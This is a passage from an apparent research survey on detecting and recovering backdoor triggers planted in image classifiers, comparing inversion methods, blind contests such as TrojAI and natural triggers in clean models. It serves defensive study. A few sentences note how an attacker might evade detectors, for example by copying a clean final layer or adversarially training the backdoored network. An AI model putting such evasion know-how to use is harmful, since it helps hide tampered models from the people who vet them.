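The recovered triggers worked on an average of 95.6% of new images across eight kinds of trigger and 11 combinations of network and data set. For patches, the rate was between 92% and 99.9%. On one CIFAR-10 network, UNICORN's patch worked 99.6% of the time and Neural Cleanse's 92.4%. For WaNet, UNICORN's trigger worked 99.95% of the time and Neural Cleanse's 62%. In one illustrated ImageNet example, the recovered patch was yellow and in the upper right corner, like the planted one, so the search partly achieved faithful recovery.

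Removing the condition on the features lowered the average success rate on one network from 94% to 65%, and the rate for patches from 99% to 68%. An extra condition cannot add better solutions to those already available, so this one must have guided the search to patterns that the search would otherwise have missed, or to ones that carry over better to new images.

All of these success rates come from backdoored models, so they don't show how often the same search would succeed on a clean one. In a separate detection test, UNICORN flagged one of 20 clean models.

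### Perturbing the network

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied PGD to the network's weights instead of the image. It multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias (the constant added to the weighted inputs) by 1 + ξ, and uses PGD to choose the values of δ and ξ, within a size limit, that most increase the loss on clean images. The search does not aim at any particular class. The resulting errors spread over many classes in a clean model, but in a backdoored model they tend to collect in the backdoor's target class, because the changed weights partly activate the backdoor.

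The outcome varied too much between runs to use alone, so BAN adds a second step. It learns a mask that separates the features needed to classify clean images correctly from the other features, then passes only the other features to the final layer. If the altered network puts a large share of the images in one class, BAN flags the model as backdoored.

BAN assumes nothing about the trigger's appearance, but it seems to work only if the backdoor responds slightly to clean images. It would probably miss the strict nine-pixel detector (τ = 4). On a grey image, the detector's sum z is 0.5. Changing the weights and the bias by 30% each, the largest change the paper illustrates, raises z to 0.65 and lowers the threshold to 2.8, so the detector stays inactive. PGD also has no gradient to follow for the detector's weights.

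BAN flagged 59 of 60 models with a BadNets patch and none of 60 clean models. It also detected all 20 models whose backdoor works on one source class and uses a trigger that varies between images. Neural Cleanse, TABOR, FeatureRE and UNICORN detected none of these 20.

The method can detect a backdoor, but it doesn't produce a trigger, so it achieves neither kind of recovery. Its weight changes can still help remove a backdoor. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to classify clean images correctly even with the altered weights, which reduced a BadNets patch's success rate from 99% to 2%. Ordinary fine-tuning left it at 88%.

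### The cost of a freer search

Allowing more kinds of change can only improve the best available change, whether or not the model has a backdoor. In a backdoored model, this helps until the allowed changes include the trigger. After that, allowing more mostly makes the other classes easier to reach. For example, a network with no limits on its changes could turn every image into an aeroplane, and a classifier with no backdoor would then label every image "aeroplane".

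FeatureRE's own tests show the effect directly. The researchers varied how much F may change an image and searched 20 Input-Aware models and 20 clean ones:

| Limit on the change to the image | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.15 (default) | 19 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 20 | 3 |

Enlarging the feature mask from 3% to 10% had a similar effect, raising detections from 17 to 19 and false alarms from zero to two. The counts are small, but they all changed in the expected direction.

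BEAGLE's flexible formula for filters and warps also made clean models easier to fool. In the CIFAR-10 test on WaNet, the changes that ABS found in clean models worked on 20% of images on average. With BEAGLE's formula, they worked on 80%, close to the 94% for backdoored models. ABS flags a model when the rate reaches 88%, so it could still tell most clean and backdoored models apart, but by a small margin. Over all 13 tests, ABS detected 219 more backdoored models with the formula, while false alarms rose only from 6 to 10 in 370 clean models.

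Xu and colleagues found a much larger drawback when they tested other groups' methods. They trained CIFAR-10 models with three network architectures. The table gives the total number of models each method flagged, out of 60 in every column.

| Method | Clean models | BadNets patch | Blend | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 56 | 59 | 34 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 10 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 37 |
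| UNICORN | 20 | 49 | 55 | 55 | 44 |
| BAN | 0 | 59 | 55 | 59 | 59 |

UNICORN flagged a third of the clean models, compared with one in 20 in its own test. This false alarm rate also makes its detections less convincing. For one architecture, it flagged eight of 20 models with a BPP backdoor and eight of 20 clean models, so its flags did not distinguish the two groups.

Both of the less restricted methods also detected fewer patch backdoors than Neural Cleanse. The narrower search of Neural Cleanse therefore seems better for defenders who expect a small patch, but they cannot rely on it if they expect a warp or an Input-Aware trigger.

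Xu and colleagues were testing competitors of their own method, and such methods can be sensitive to their settings. FeatureRE's original tests also included an extra step to screen out universal perturbations, and a retest without that step would probably flag more clean models. Neural Cleanse can raise false alarms too, and it flagged 16% of the clean TrojAI models in Cheng and colleagues' tests. The exact rates probably don't carry over to other models, but the contrast within the table is large.

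The contrast may come partly from how the methods classify a model as backdoored. Neural Cleanse compares the classes of one model with each other, so a change that makes every class easier to reach need not produce an outlier. FeatureRE uses a fixed success-rate threshold, which a more flexible search will reach more often on any model.

A method with too few constraints can also miss a backdoor. BTI-DBF, another method that separates features with a mask, originally had no penalty on the mask's size, so the mask grew to cover almost every feature and left almost none in the group that should have contained the backdoor. The method detected only 5 of 20 models with a BadNets patch, but it detected 18 after Xu and colleagues added a size penalty.

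Xu and colleagues suggest that the newer methods do worse on patches because a patch backdoor leaves weaker traces in the features than WaNet or Input-Aware does. They cite a classifier given only the features outside the mask, which had a loss of 0.26 in a BadNets model and 2.34 in a WaNet model. However, the mask in the WaNet model covered 90% of the features, so the classifier may have had too little information left to do better than guessing evenly among the ten classes, which gives a loss of 2.30. Their explanation could still be right, but this measurement is weak evidence for it.

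### Detection without a trigger search

Two methods from 2026 avoid the trade-off in its usual form because they do not search for an input change at all. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, examine only the weights and biases of the final layer. That layer gives class i the score wᵢ·f(x) + bᵢ, where f(x) is the list of features. If a trigger shifts the features by d, the target class t beats every other class j only when

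(wₜ − wⱼ)·(f(x) + d) + (bₜ − bⱼ) > 0

Training can do this by strengthening wₜ in the direction of d or by raising bₜ, depending on the network and the trigger. In one model with a Blend backdoor, for example, the target class had the largest bias but ordinary average weights. The method, called DFBScanner, therefore combines several measures of how unusual each class's parameters are and compares the result with a profile of clean models.

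DFBScanner needs no images and takes about a millisecond per model. Yu and colleagues report that it detected 97.17% of backdoored models and flagged 0.95% of clean ones. The benchmark contained more than 5,000 backdoored models with 20 kinds of trigger, including patches, and the detection rate is for all of them combined. The method assumes that planting the backdoor disturbs the final layer. An attacker who controls training might avoid this by copying the final layer of a clean model and training only the earlier layers.

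Even a false-alarm rate below 1% matters when a website scans every model it hosts. If 10 of 10,000 models had backdoors, DFBScanner would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 95 clean models. Someone would need another method to tell which alarms were real, because DFBScanner does not produce a trigger to test.

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a method that checks incoming images instead of the model and needs only the model's predictions. TRIM divides an image into regions, repaints one region at a time to fit its surroundings, and has the model classify the result. If the label changes, TRIM treats the region as a possible trigger. It then repaints all such regions together and uses the model's prediction for the resulting image. The lowest attack success rate they report is 1.16%, and the highest clean accuracy is 87.87%.

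TRIM works only after the attacker uses the trigger, but it can then recover the planted pattern itself, because the region it cuts out may contain that pattern. Cutting out a region suits patches well. The tests also include blended triggers, but repainting one region of a blended image leaves the rest of the trigger in place, so TRIM can succeed on these only if the backdoor fails when part of its pattern is missing.

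TRIM must also limit how much it repaints. Removing a digit from a speed-limit sign can change the label even when the image has no trigger, and removing the whole sign almost certainly will. TRIM therefore skips large regions, which probably contain the main object. With a higher size limit, TRIM could remove larger triggers, but it would also erase more of what the model needs to classify clean images.

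## Blind tests with triggers unknown to the searcher

Researchers who plant a trigger and then search for it can adjust the search until it works. They may do this without meaning to, for instance by choosing a size limit or threshold after seeing which values find the trigger. Methods often do worse when another group tests them, as UNICORN and ABS did.

In a blind test, one group plants the backdoors and another searches for them without knowing the triggers. The searchers can't fit their method to a trigger they haven't seen, so their success is better evidence of what a defender could do. But in most tests the searchers still know something a real defender usually wouldn't, such as what kind of trigger to expect, which class is the target, or that exactly one of two models has a backdoor.

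### The TrojAI contests

TrojAI, the US programme whose models appear in several of the experiments above, ran blind tests of detectors over about four years. It started in 2020 under IARPA, an agency that sponsors research for the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests. For each round, the evaluators trained a mixture of clean and backdoored models and withheld the test models from the teams, who submitted programs to predict which models had backdoors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a public leaderboard, which was also open to teams outside the programme. The first image-classification round was in June 2020, and later rounds added object detection, text, game-playing agents and malware detection.

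The contests hid the individual triggers better than they hid the general kind of trigger. The programme published sets of models that teams could study to learn what to expect. Cheng and colleagues used one set this way to guide BEAGLE's searches of other models. Such knowledge matters because Huster and Ekwedike's detector could be much less accurate when they calibrated it on one round and tested it on another.

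Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially the later ones, when the models were larger. The main alternative was weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. Weight analysis was much faster, and it worked best on small models when the team had reference models for comparison. In large networks, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation in the weights. Yu and colleagues' scan of the final layer is a form of weight analysis, so its high detection rate may not carry over to much larger networks.

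This ranking covers all the programme's tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about patches in images. Reese and colleagues found that a detector built for one kind of data often failed on another, and that the teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods.

Teams also did not have to recover the trigger in the detection rounds, so the success of trigger inversion in these contests is weaker evidence of functional recovery, and weaker still of faithful recovery. Natural triggers in some clean models made even detection harder.

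In its last year, the programme added rounds in which teams had to repair models, including an image-classification round in June 2024. Wang and colleagues' retraining experiments suggest that a recovered pattern can help repair a model even if it differs from the planted trigger. But Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. The repairs reduced the threat, but a defender could not be certain that they had eliminated it.

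### Choosing between two networks

Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, ran a smaller blind test in which the searchers used an ordinary adversarial attack. A red team trained pairs of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one clean and one backdoored. To create the backdoor, the team drew a small red triangle in the top left corner of 20% of the training images and labelled those images "truck". The two networks differed in accuracy on clean images by only 0.4% on average, and the triangle triggered the backdoor about 90% of the time. A blue team then had to identify the backdoored network in each pair.

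The blue team's most successful method used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack from which PGD grew. They guessed that the backdoored network would be easier to push towards a wrong class. For each network M and step size η, they calculated

C(M, η) = Σ L( x − η·sign(∇ₓL(x, t)), t )

where the sum runs over images x and wrong classes t. They repeated this for 15 step sizes and accused the network with the lower total loss. If one step raises the probability of class t to 0.5 in the first network and to 0.2 in the second, for example, the losses are 0.69 and 1.61, and suspicion falls on the first. (The paper once states this rule with the sign reversed, but its worked example uses the version given here.)

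The blue team also tried four other methods. In the first, the team added random noise to the images and compared how quickly each network's accuracy fell. The second, integrated gradients, estimates how much each pixel contributes to an answer. The third, a crosscoder, learns a shared list of features for two networks, which lets researchers look for features that only one network has. The fourth, MELBO, searches for changes to a network's internal activations that alter its output as much as possible.

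| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| FGSM, truck as the only target | 100% of 50 pairs |
| FGSM, all target classes | 82% of 50 pairs |
| Integrated gradients | 11 of 15 pairs |
| Crosscoder | 9 of 15 pairs |
| Random noise | 58% |
| MELBO | 43% |

Someone guessing would get at least 41 of 50 pairs right about three times in a million, so FGSM clearly detected a real difference. They would get at least 11 of 15 right about 6% of the time, so the integrated gradients result is much less convincing.

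The 100% figure depends on a hint. The blue team used the first four hints prepared by the red team, and the fourth was that trucks made up 27.95% of the labels in the poisoned training set and 10% in the clean one. This identifies the target class and nearly reveals the poisoning rate, because relabelling 20% of a balanced set as trucks raises their share to 28%. A defender with only the finished model wouldn't have these figures. They could still try each of the ten classes in turn, but Balappanawar and colleagues don't report whether "truck" would have stood out. All 50 pairs also had the same trigger and target, so the perfect score is evidence about only one backdoor.

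FGSM probably did not exploit the triangle. When the blue team let the attack alter only one colour channel, it chose correctly 82% of the time with red, 80% with green and 84% with blue. An attack that imitated a red triangle should have done best with red. The backdoored network seems to have been easier to push towards "truck" in general, perhaps because it had seen so many images with that label. The experiment did not include a network trained on equally unbalanced labels without the triangle, which would have tested this explanation.

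The blue team looked for the trigger in the adversarial images and in the changes to their red channel, but saw no recognisable pattern. Such a pattern is hard to see because a single FGSM step changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, up or down, so the size of the change doesn't indicate where a small trigger belongs. The triangle was easier to locate in an image that already contained it. When the blue team applied integrated gradients to such an image, the pixels in the top left corner stood out in both networks, and more strongly in the backdoored one.

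In a second round of the game, neither network had a backdoor, but the red team had trained one of them on adversarial examples to make it more robust. FGSM again correctly identified the less robust network. The test therefore responds to differences in robustness, whatever their cause, and could wrongly flag a clean network if it is the less robust of the two. An attacker might also evade the test by adversarially training the backdoored network. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training made a sticker backdoor stronger.

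The blue team knew that exactly one network in each pair had a backdoor. This removed the problem of false alarms, which a defender with one suspect model can't avoid. Having a similar clean network for comparison was also a large advantage, because it is hard to interpret how easily an attack pushes a network towards "truck" without knowing what is normal for that kind of network.

### Recognising the trigger in a picture

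Neither of these tests gave credit for recovering a trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether a person can recognise the trigger from the pictures a search produces, which is closer to recovery. They planted 12 backdoors in one ImageNet network by fine-tuning it on poisoned data, which lowered its accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

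| Kind of trigger | Planted triggers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92% to 98% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82% to 100% |
| Natural object | Fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | 31% to 43% |

Casper and colleagues pasted the patches, which measured 64 × 64 pixels (about 8% of the image), in random places. They varied the colours, added noise and blurred the edges so that the network couldn't just learn to look for a sharp border. For a style trigger, an algorithm repainted the whole image in the colours and texture of another picture. For a natural-object trigger, they changed only the labels of photographs that already contained the object, so a photograph with a fork in it was labelled "cicada". Half of the patches and styles worked on images from any class, and the other half worked only on images from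 one source class.

They then ran nine search methods on the network, aiming each at the right target class. Each method produced 100 pictures per trigger, and they kept the ten with the lowest loss. A separate group of 100 people for each method used its pictures to try to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time. If people either recognised the trigger or guessed at random, they recognised it about 42% of the time.

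The test was blind only for the people who looked at the pictures. Casper and colleagues, who ran the searches, had planted the triggers themselves, and they adjusted the settings of TABOR, the descendant of Neural Cleanse, to suit those triggers. Even with this help, TABOR was among the worst methods. It had worked when they repeated its original experiments on triggers of a few pixels, so it seems to have failed here because the triggers were larger and more varied.

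A low survey score is evidence that TABOR did not faithfully recover the planted triggers, but TABOR may still have found patterns that activated the backdoors. The survey measured whether people could recognise a picture, and Qiao and colleagues found that a pattern can work without resembling the planted trigger.

Methods from research on adversarial attacks did well. Two of the best were versions of an attack called robust feature-level adversaries, which changes a patch through an image generator instead of pixel by pixel. A generator G turns a list of numbers z into a picture. The simpler version of the attack leaves the generator as it is and solves, in outline,

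minimise (1/n) Σᵢ L( paste(G(z), xᵢ), t ) over z

with the patch in random places and under random distortions. (In practice, the search adjusts numbers inside the generator too.) The gradient passes through the network and then through the generator, which has learned to draw things that resemble photographs. The search can therefore hardly return faint noise, and it tends towards shapes and textures that a person can describe. The second version trains the generator itself, so that it can quickly produce many different patches.

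SNAFUE, another of the best methods, replaces the generated patches with real pictures:

1. It makes ten adversarial patches with the generator.
2. It runs these patches and about 265,000 natural pictures through the suspect network and records the features just before the final layer.
3. It keeps the 300 natural pictures whose features are most similar to those of the patches, leaving out any that the network already considers a likely example of the target class.
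4. It pastes each of the 300 onto test images and returns the ten that raise the target class's probability most.

The remaining method in the leading group searched for a whole image that maximises the target class's score, using a small network that favours smooth patterns to generate it. The leading methods all restrict what the result may look like. PGD limits only the size of the change, which makes the result faint but doesn't make it recognisable.

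No method helped people recognise the style triggers. People scored highest overall when they saw the pictures from all nine methods together, though not by a statistically significant margin. Because surveys are expensive, Casper and colleagues also used CLIP in place of people to select among the eight options, but people did better.

A trigger can be hard to recognise even when it is visible in the image. In a separate experiment, Casper and colleagues gave 16 attribution methods images that already contained a patch trigger and checked whether the methods highlighted the patch. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all. Only occlusion beat it consistently. Occlusion covers one region at a time and measures how the output changes, much as TRIM does when it repaints regions.

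### Four secret triggers

The benchmark led to a public competition, which Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, it offered a $4,000 bounty and ended on 22 March 2024. One challenge was to beat the 49% record on the benchmark's 12 triggers, and Yun's team did so with an improved version of the trained generator. However, the contestants already knew those triggers, so they could have fitted their methods to them.

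The other challenge was properly blind. The network contained four more backdoors whose triggers the organisers had kept secret, and contestants could use any means to identify them. They knew that the triggers were natural objects, and presumably also the target classes, since the organisers describe only the triggers as secret. Five entries made these guesses:

| Entry | Spoon, labelled "lawn mower" | Carrot, labelled "drum" | Chair, labelled "coho salmon" | Potted plant, labelled "punching bag" |
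|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun's team | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore's team | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", so 15 of the 20 guesses were right. This is strong evidence that a search can identify some unknown triggers, because the contestants had no list of options and there are a great many possible objects. The backdoors were also weak, succeeding only 18% to 40% of the time. Strength doesn't seem to explain which ones the contestants found, since four of the five entries identified the chair, the weakest trigger, and three identified the potted plant, the strongest.

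The wrong guesses included a barrel and a basket, which both look rather like a drum, and boxing gloves, which go with a punching bag. In these cases, the search had probably found ordinary features of the target class instead of the trigger, as PGD tends to do. To prevent this, Yun's team and Moore's team penalised patches that resembled the target class. Tagade and Rumbelow changed their objective after noticing that maximising the class score favoured the class's natural features and hid subtler ones such as triggers.

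The two entries that named all four triggers also had something else to separate triggers from ordinary features, namely a clean network. Yun's team compared how the clean and backdoored networks confused classes, and used this to select patches. Nicolson did not search for an image at all. His method, TextCAVs, uses CLIP to turn a word into a direction v among the suspect network's internal activations a, and then calculates

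sensitivity to the word = v · ∇ₐZₜ

which is the rate at which the target class's score rises when the activations move in that direction. He ranked words by how much more sensitive the backdoored network was than a clean ImageNet network. The word "grass" might raise the score for "lawn mower" in both networks, so it would drop out of the comparison, while "spoon" should matter only in the backdoored one.

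The clean network was easy to obtain here because Casper and colleagues had planted the backdoors in a standard ImageNet model. Someone who receives a model for an unusual task from an untrusted source may have no comparable clean network. TextCAVs also requires a word for the trigger. It suits a backdoor that responds to any spoon, since naming the object is enough to recover the trigger faithfully, but it could not reproduce a particular sticker or identify its position.

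Moore's team, whose members also worked on evaluating detectors for TrojAI, came closest to ordinary trigger inversion. They optimised an adversarial patch by gradient descent, had CLIP describe it in words, then gave both the patch and the description to an image generator to produce a clearer picture. Some captions in their *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024) match or resemble the triggers. The caption for the fork trigger mentions a fork on a plate, the one for the sandwich mentions a hamburger with lettuce and tomato, and the one for the strawberry patch mentions a piece of fruit with a bite taken out of it. The captions for the style triggers failed in a familiar way, describing something close to the target class instead of the style. The caption for jaguar style, whose target class was a breed of dog, described a dog standing in the grass, and the caption for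 elephant skin, whose target was ice cream, described a plate of food.

Casper and colleagues conclude that, across the benchmark and the competition, several methods helped people identify all the patch and natural-object triggers, but style triggers remained hard to identify. The patch result covers large pictures of familiar things. The attacker pasted these in random places during training, so the searcher did not need to find a particular position. A 3 × 3 checkerboard in a fixed corner has no everyday name, and an image generator trained on photographs is unlikely to draw it.

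## Trigger-like patterns in models nobody attacked

Some contestants in the blind competition seem to have found ordinary features of drums instead of the planted trigger for "drum". The same search could find such features in a clean model, and a defender might then report a backdoor that doesn't exist. A working pattern is therefore weaker evidence of a planted backdoor if clean models often have such patterns.

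### A survey of public models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 normally trained models that their creators had put online. Forty were image classifiers, half for ImageNet and half for CIFAR-10, 14 were text classifiers, and two were models for analysing program code. The researchers took 20 kinds of planted backdoor from earlier work and looked for changes of the same form that already worked on the clean models. They called a change that worked a natural backdoor if it was no larger than the corresponding planted trigger.

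They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Older searches found only patches: 24 with Neural Cleanse, 53 with ABS, and 65 with the two-tanh method that Tao and colleagues had designed to replace the mask.

In one ImageNet model, a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, sent 94% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. The results for six kinds of change in the CIFAR-10 models were:

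| Kind of change | Average success over 20 clean models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Half of another image pasted in | 99.95% | 99.9% to 100% |
| Patch | 88% | 76% to 96% |
| Blend | 86% | 61% to 99.9% |
| Colour filter | 68% | 30% to 94% |
| Input-Aware | 58% | 37% to 82% |
| WaNet warp | 32% | 19% to 46% |

These figures use the best result for each model from five or six target classes, so they overstate how vulnerable a typical class is. The first row is hardly surprising, because a person might also call a picture an aeroplane if half of it shows one. The total of 315 counts such changes as backdoors, which makes it less alarming.

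Three of these 20 clean models had a patch that worked more than 95% of the time. Popovic and colleagues use 95% as their threshold, so their method would raise three false alarms if it found the same patches. No warp worked on even half of the images, so a highly effective warp is better evidence of tampering than a highly effective patch.

Tao and colleagues conclude from their survey that clean models can be more vulnerable than backdoored ones, because natural triggers are often smaller than planted ones. They compare the 22 × 22 patch with a planted trigger that covered 4.6% of the image. But an attacker chooses the size of a planted trigger, while a search looks for the smallest pattern that works, so it's fairer to run the same search on both kinds of model. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) did this in *EX-RAY* with five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models. The average size of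 the patterns they found was 25.8 in the clean models and 19 in the backdoored ones. The backdoors made smaller patterns possible, but the difference was modest.

There are few recent figures for image models. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports searches for triggers in clean classifiers of MNIST digits, German traffic signs and faces. The trigger recovered from each classifier favoured one class, with success rates of 81%, 74% and 90% respectively. These results show that natural triggers still occur, but three data sets are too few to estimate how common they are in recent models.

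### Real but fragile features

Natural triggers might be accidents of a particular network's weights, or they might reflect something in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples reflect the data. They proposed that images contain patterns that predict the class well but are so fragile that a small change can destroy or reverse them. People can't make sense of these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use them.

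*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes the main test of this idea. Researchers altered images so that a network assigned them to a wrong class, labeled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. A picture of a dog might be labeled "cat", with only fragile patterns connecting it to cats. The new network still learned to classify ordinary images, so the patterns must have contained real information about the classes.

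Later researchers have disputed how much this explanation accounts for. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples don't use such features but exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful fragile features are. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations of images from them alone.

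The original account also does not fully fit patches, because a patch changes a few pixels strongly and may show something a person can recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests a version that fits better, in which many fragile features respond to small but highly predictive parts of an object, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

For example, Liu and colleagues ran their search on a clean ImageNet model, and it produced a 25 × 25 patch with what look like the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird. When they pasted the patch into the top left corner of hummingbird pictures, the model labelled 78% of them as juncos.

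Suppose a network gives a hummingbird picture a score of 5 for "hummingbird" and 1 for "junco", and that a junco's beak adds 6 to the junco score. Pasting the beak into the picture raises the junco score to 7, so the label changes to "junco". In the training data, the beak appears only on juncos and is never pasted into hummingbird pictures, so giving it this much weight causes no errors for training to correct.

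The same thing can happen with features that aren't part of the object. Tao and colleagues imagine a face data set in which one person always wears the same unusual glasses. The glasses could then become a trigger for that person. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* gives the example of a model that associates cows with grass.

If natural triggers come from the data, different networks trained on the same data should share them. In their survey, Tao and colleagues made triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once and tried them on five others. Most worked more than 70% of the time, which would be unlikely if they exploited flaws specific to one network's weights. However, requiring a trigger to work on three networks favours triggers that also work on others. When the researchers made triggers on two VGG networks instead, most worked much less well outside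 that family. They also didn't test whether changing the training data changed the triggers. The data are probably a major cause, but the network's design seems to matter too.

Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on fragile features, so it provides another test of whether natural triggers depend on them. Tao and colleagues searched five ImageNet networks trained this way. With mild adversarial training, they still found small patches that worked more than 70% of the time. With the strongest, the patch had to be much larger than their size limit, but accuracy on clean images was only 56%, compared with 76% for ordinary training. Small natural triggers therefore seem to depend partly on fragile features, though mild adversarial training does not remove these triggers.

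### Comparing a trigger with the difference between two classes

If a natural trigger uses features that normally distinguish its target class, a defender could check which features a recovered pattern uses. EX-RAY applies this idea to patterns found by another search, such as ABS, to judge whether they are natural.

Suppose the pattern turns images of class s into class t. Let A be the part of the network up to some late layer and B the rest. For an image x from class s and an image y from class t, EX-RAY looks for the smallest mask M over the features such that

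B( (1 − M)·A(x) + M·A(y) ) gives class t

B( (1 − M)·A(y) + M·A(x) ) gives class s

Swapping the features under the mask must change the label of images of s to t and the label of images of t to s. Both conditions are needed because an image can change class either by gaining features of t or by losing features of s. In one test, requiring only the first condition detected 157 backdoored models, while requiring both detected 198 with the same number of false alarms.

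EX-RAY computes one mask, M₁, from ordinary images of the two classes. It computes another, M₂, from images of class s with and without the recovered pattern. It then measures their overlap:

Σ min(M₁, M₂) / min( ΣM₁, ΣM₂ )

A high overlap means the pattern relies on the natural difference between the classes. Suppose a layer has five features and M₁ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). A pattern with M₂ = (0, 0, 0.8, 0, 1) has an overlap of 1 and looks natural, while one with M₂ = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.2) has an overlap of 0.1 and looks planted. Two separate optimisations can find different masks that have the same effect, so EX-RAY also tests each mask in place of the other. If the labels still swap more than 80% of the time, it classifies the pattern as natural.

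Liu and colleagues tested this on the TrojAI contest models, where natural triggers had caused many false alarms. In the second round, for instance, some clean models had to distinguish two blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small central symbol. A search could turn one sign into the other by drawing that symbol. The planted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, and a search that allowed the largest size flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. The table shows the results for polygon patches with smaller size limits:

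| TrojAI round | Backdoored models detected, ABS | With EX-RAY | Clean models flagged, ABS | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 72% | 39% | 3% |
| 3 | 93% | 79% | 41% | 9% |
| 4 | 96% | 73% | 70% | 11% |

In all their tests on these rounds and on ImageNet models, including those with colour filters, EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms. Liu and colleagues call the resulting loss of detections small, but in round 2 the number of missed polygon backdoors rose from 22 to 78 out of 276. EX-RAY is still worth using when backdoors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 models had backdoors, ABS alone would raise about 9 correct alarms and 391 false ones at the round 2 rates. Adding EX-RAY would leave about 7 correct alarms and 34 false ones.

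The improvement also held on models whose status the contest organisers kept secret. In round 4, the AUC rose from 55%, barely better than chance, to 90%. The researchers had tuned their settings on the published models from the same round, so a defender without such examples might do worse.

Two errors show when EX-RAY fails. In one clean model, the two classes were so similar that almost any small disturbance changed the label. The recovered pattern didn't resemble the natural difference between them, so EX-RAY wrongly classified it as planted. In a backdoored model, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the two classes differed mainly in whether the sign's border was red or white. The trigger used much the same features as the border, so EX-RAY classified it as natural. An attacker who chose such a trigger on purpose would exploit the limit Khaddaj and colleagues identified, that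 planted and natural features can't be told apart without assumptions about the attack.

An attacker who controls training can also make triggered images activate the network much as real images of the target class do. EX-RAY could detect a model trained this way only by also flagging 65% of clean models. However, the attack reduced the backdoored model's accuracy from 89% to 82%, which might make a customer suspicious.

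### Whether the origin matters

In EX-RAY, Liu and colleagues argue that a scanner should ignore natural triggers. They consider these triggers inevitable wherever two classes look alike, and think it unfair to blame a model's creators for them. In their view, users can allow for these weaknesses but should not use a model that someone has deliberately corrupted. In their survey a year later, Tao and colleagues define a backdoor without regard to its origin and call natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones, since an attacker can exploit either kind. All six people who wrote EX-RAY also worked on the survey, so the two positions reflect the papers' different purposes more than a dispute between rival groups.

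Someone investigating an attack needs to know whether a trigger was planted or arose naturally. If it was planted, a supplier or data source is compromised, and other models from there may be too. A natural trigger gives no reason to suspect anyone. Someone who only wants to make a model safe to use may not need to know the trigger's origin, because a working patch on a stop sign has the same effect either way.

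Unlike an attacker who planted a trigger and already knows it, one who wants to use a natural trigger has to search for it. The survey assumes that this attacker has the model and some sample images. Keeping the model private makes the search harder, but the attacker can still succeed if triggers found on a similar public model also work on the private one.

Removing natural triggers also reduces a model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models not to respond to the patterns their search had found, then searched again. In the backdoored models, the average size of a working pattern rose from 19 to 97, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. In the clean models, the size rose only from 25.8 to 60.2, and accuracy fell by almost three points. The reason may be that natural triggers share features with the classes. A network trained not to respond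 to a junco's beak, for example, would become worse at recognising juncos.

Stronger retraining can give more protection. Tao and colleagues repeatedly generated new patches during training and taught a CIFAR-10 model to resist them. Afterward, the best patch a new search could find worked 27% of the time, down from 95%, and the model's accuracy fell by two points. The protection mostly covered similar changes. Pasting in half of another image still worked every time, and changing the image's overall style still worked 73% of the time.

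The choice of patterns for retraining matters too. Tao and colleagues found that retraining a classifier of photographed house numbers with their own small triggers raised the average size of a working pattern from 33 to 83 pixels. Retraining with universal perturbations, an ordinary adversarial attack, lowered it to 24 pixels, making the model easier to fool with a small patch.
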